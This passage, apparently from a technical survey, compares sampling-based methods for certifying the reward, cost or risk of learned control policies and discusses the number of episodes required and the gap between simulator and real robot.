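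| Kumar and colleagues | Many noisy episodes and a budget for observation errors | Games with 84 × 84 pixel images | A lower bound on expected reward, with 95% confidence |
| Li and colleagues | The same | Simulated lunar lander | A lower bound on risk-adjusted reward, with 99% confidence |
| Herceg and Antunes | A linear model, sampled disturbances and a limit on the shift | Two state variables, ten steps | An upper bound on average cost, with 95% confidence |
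| Pantazis and Chong | Independent trajectories and a limit on the shift | Two state variables, 25 steps | Regions for each step and a limit on the probability of leaving them |

Methods that need only episodes or trajectories work for a neural network of any size. Pantazis and Chong don't test a trained policy, but nothing in their proof depends on how the policy works. The drawback is the number of runs required. On a physical robot, 10,000 one-minute episodes take about a week of continuous operation, and the policy must stay fixed throughout. Engineers will usually collect the episodes in a simulator instead, but the certificate then applies to the simulator. To cover the real robot, the budget B or the distance μ has to be large enough to account for the difference between the two, which simulated episodes alone cannot measure.
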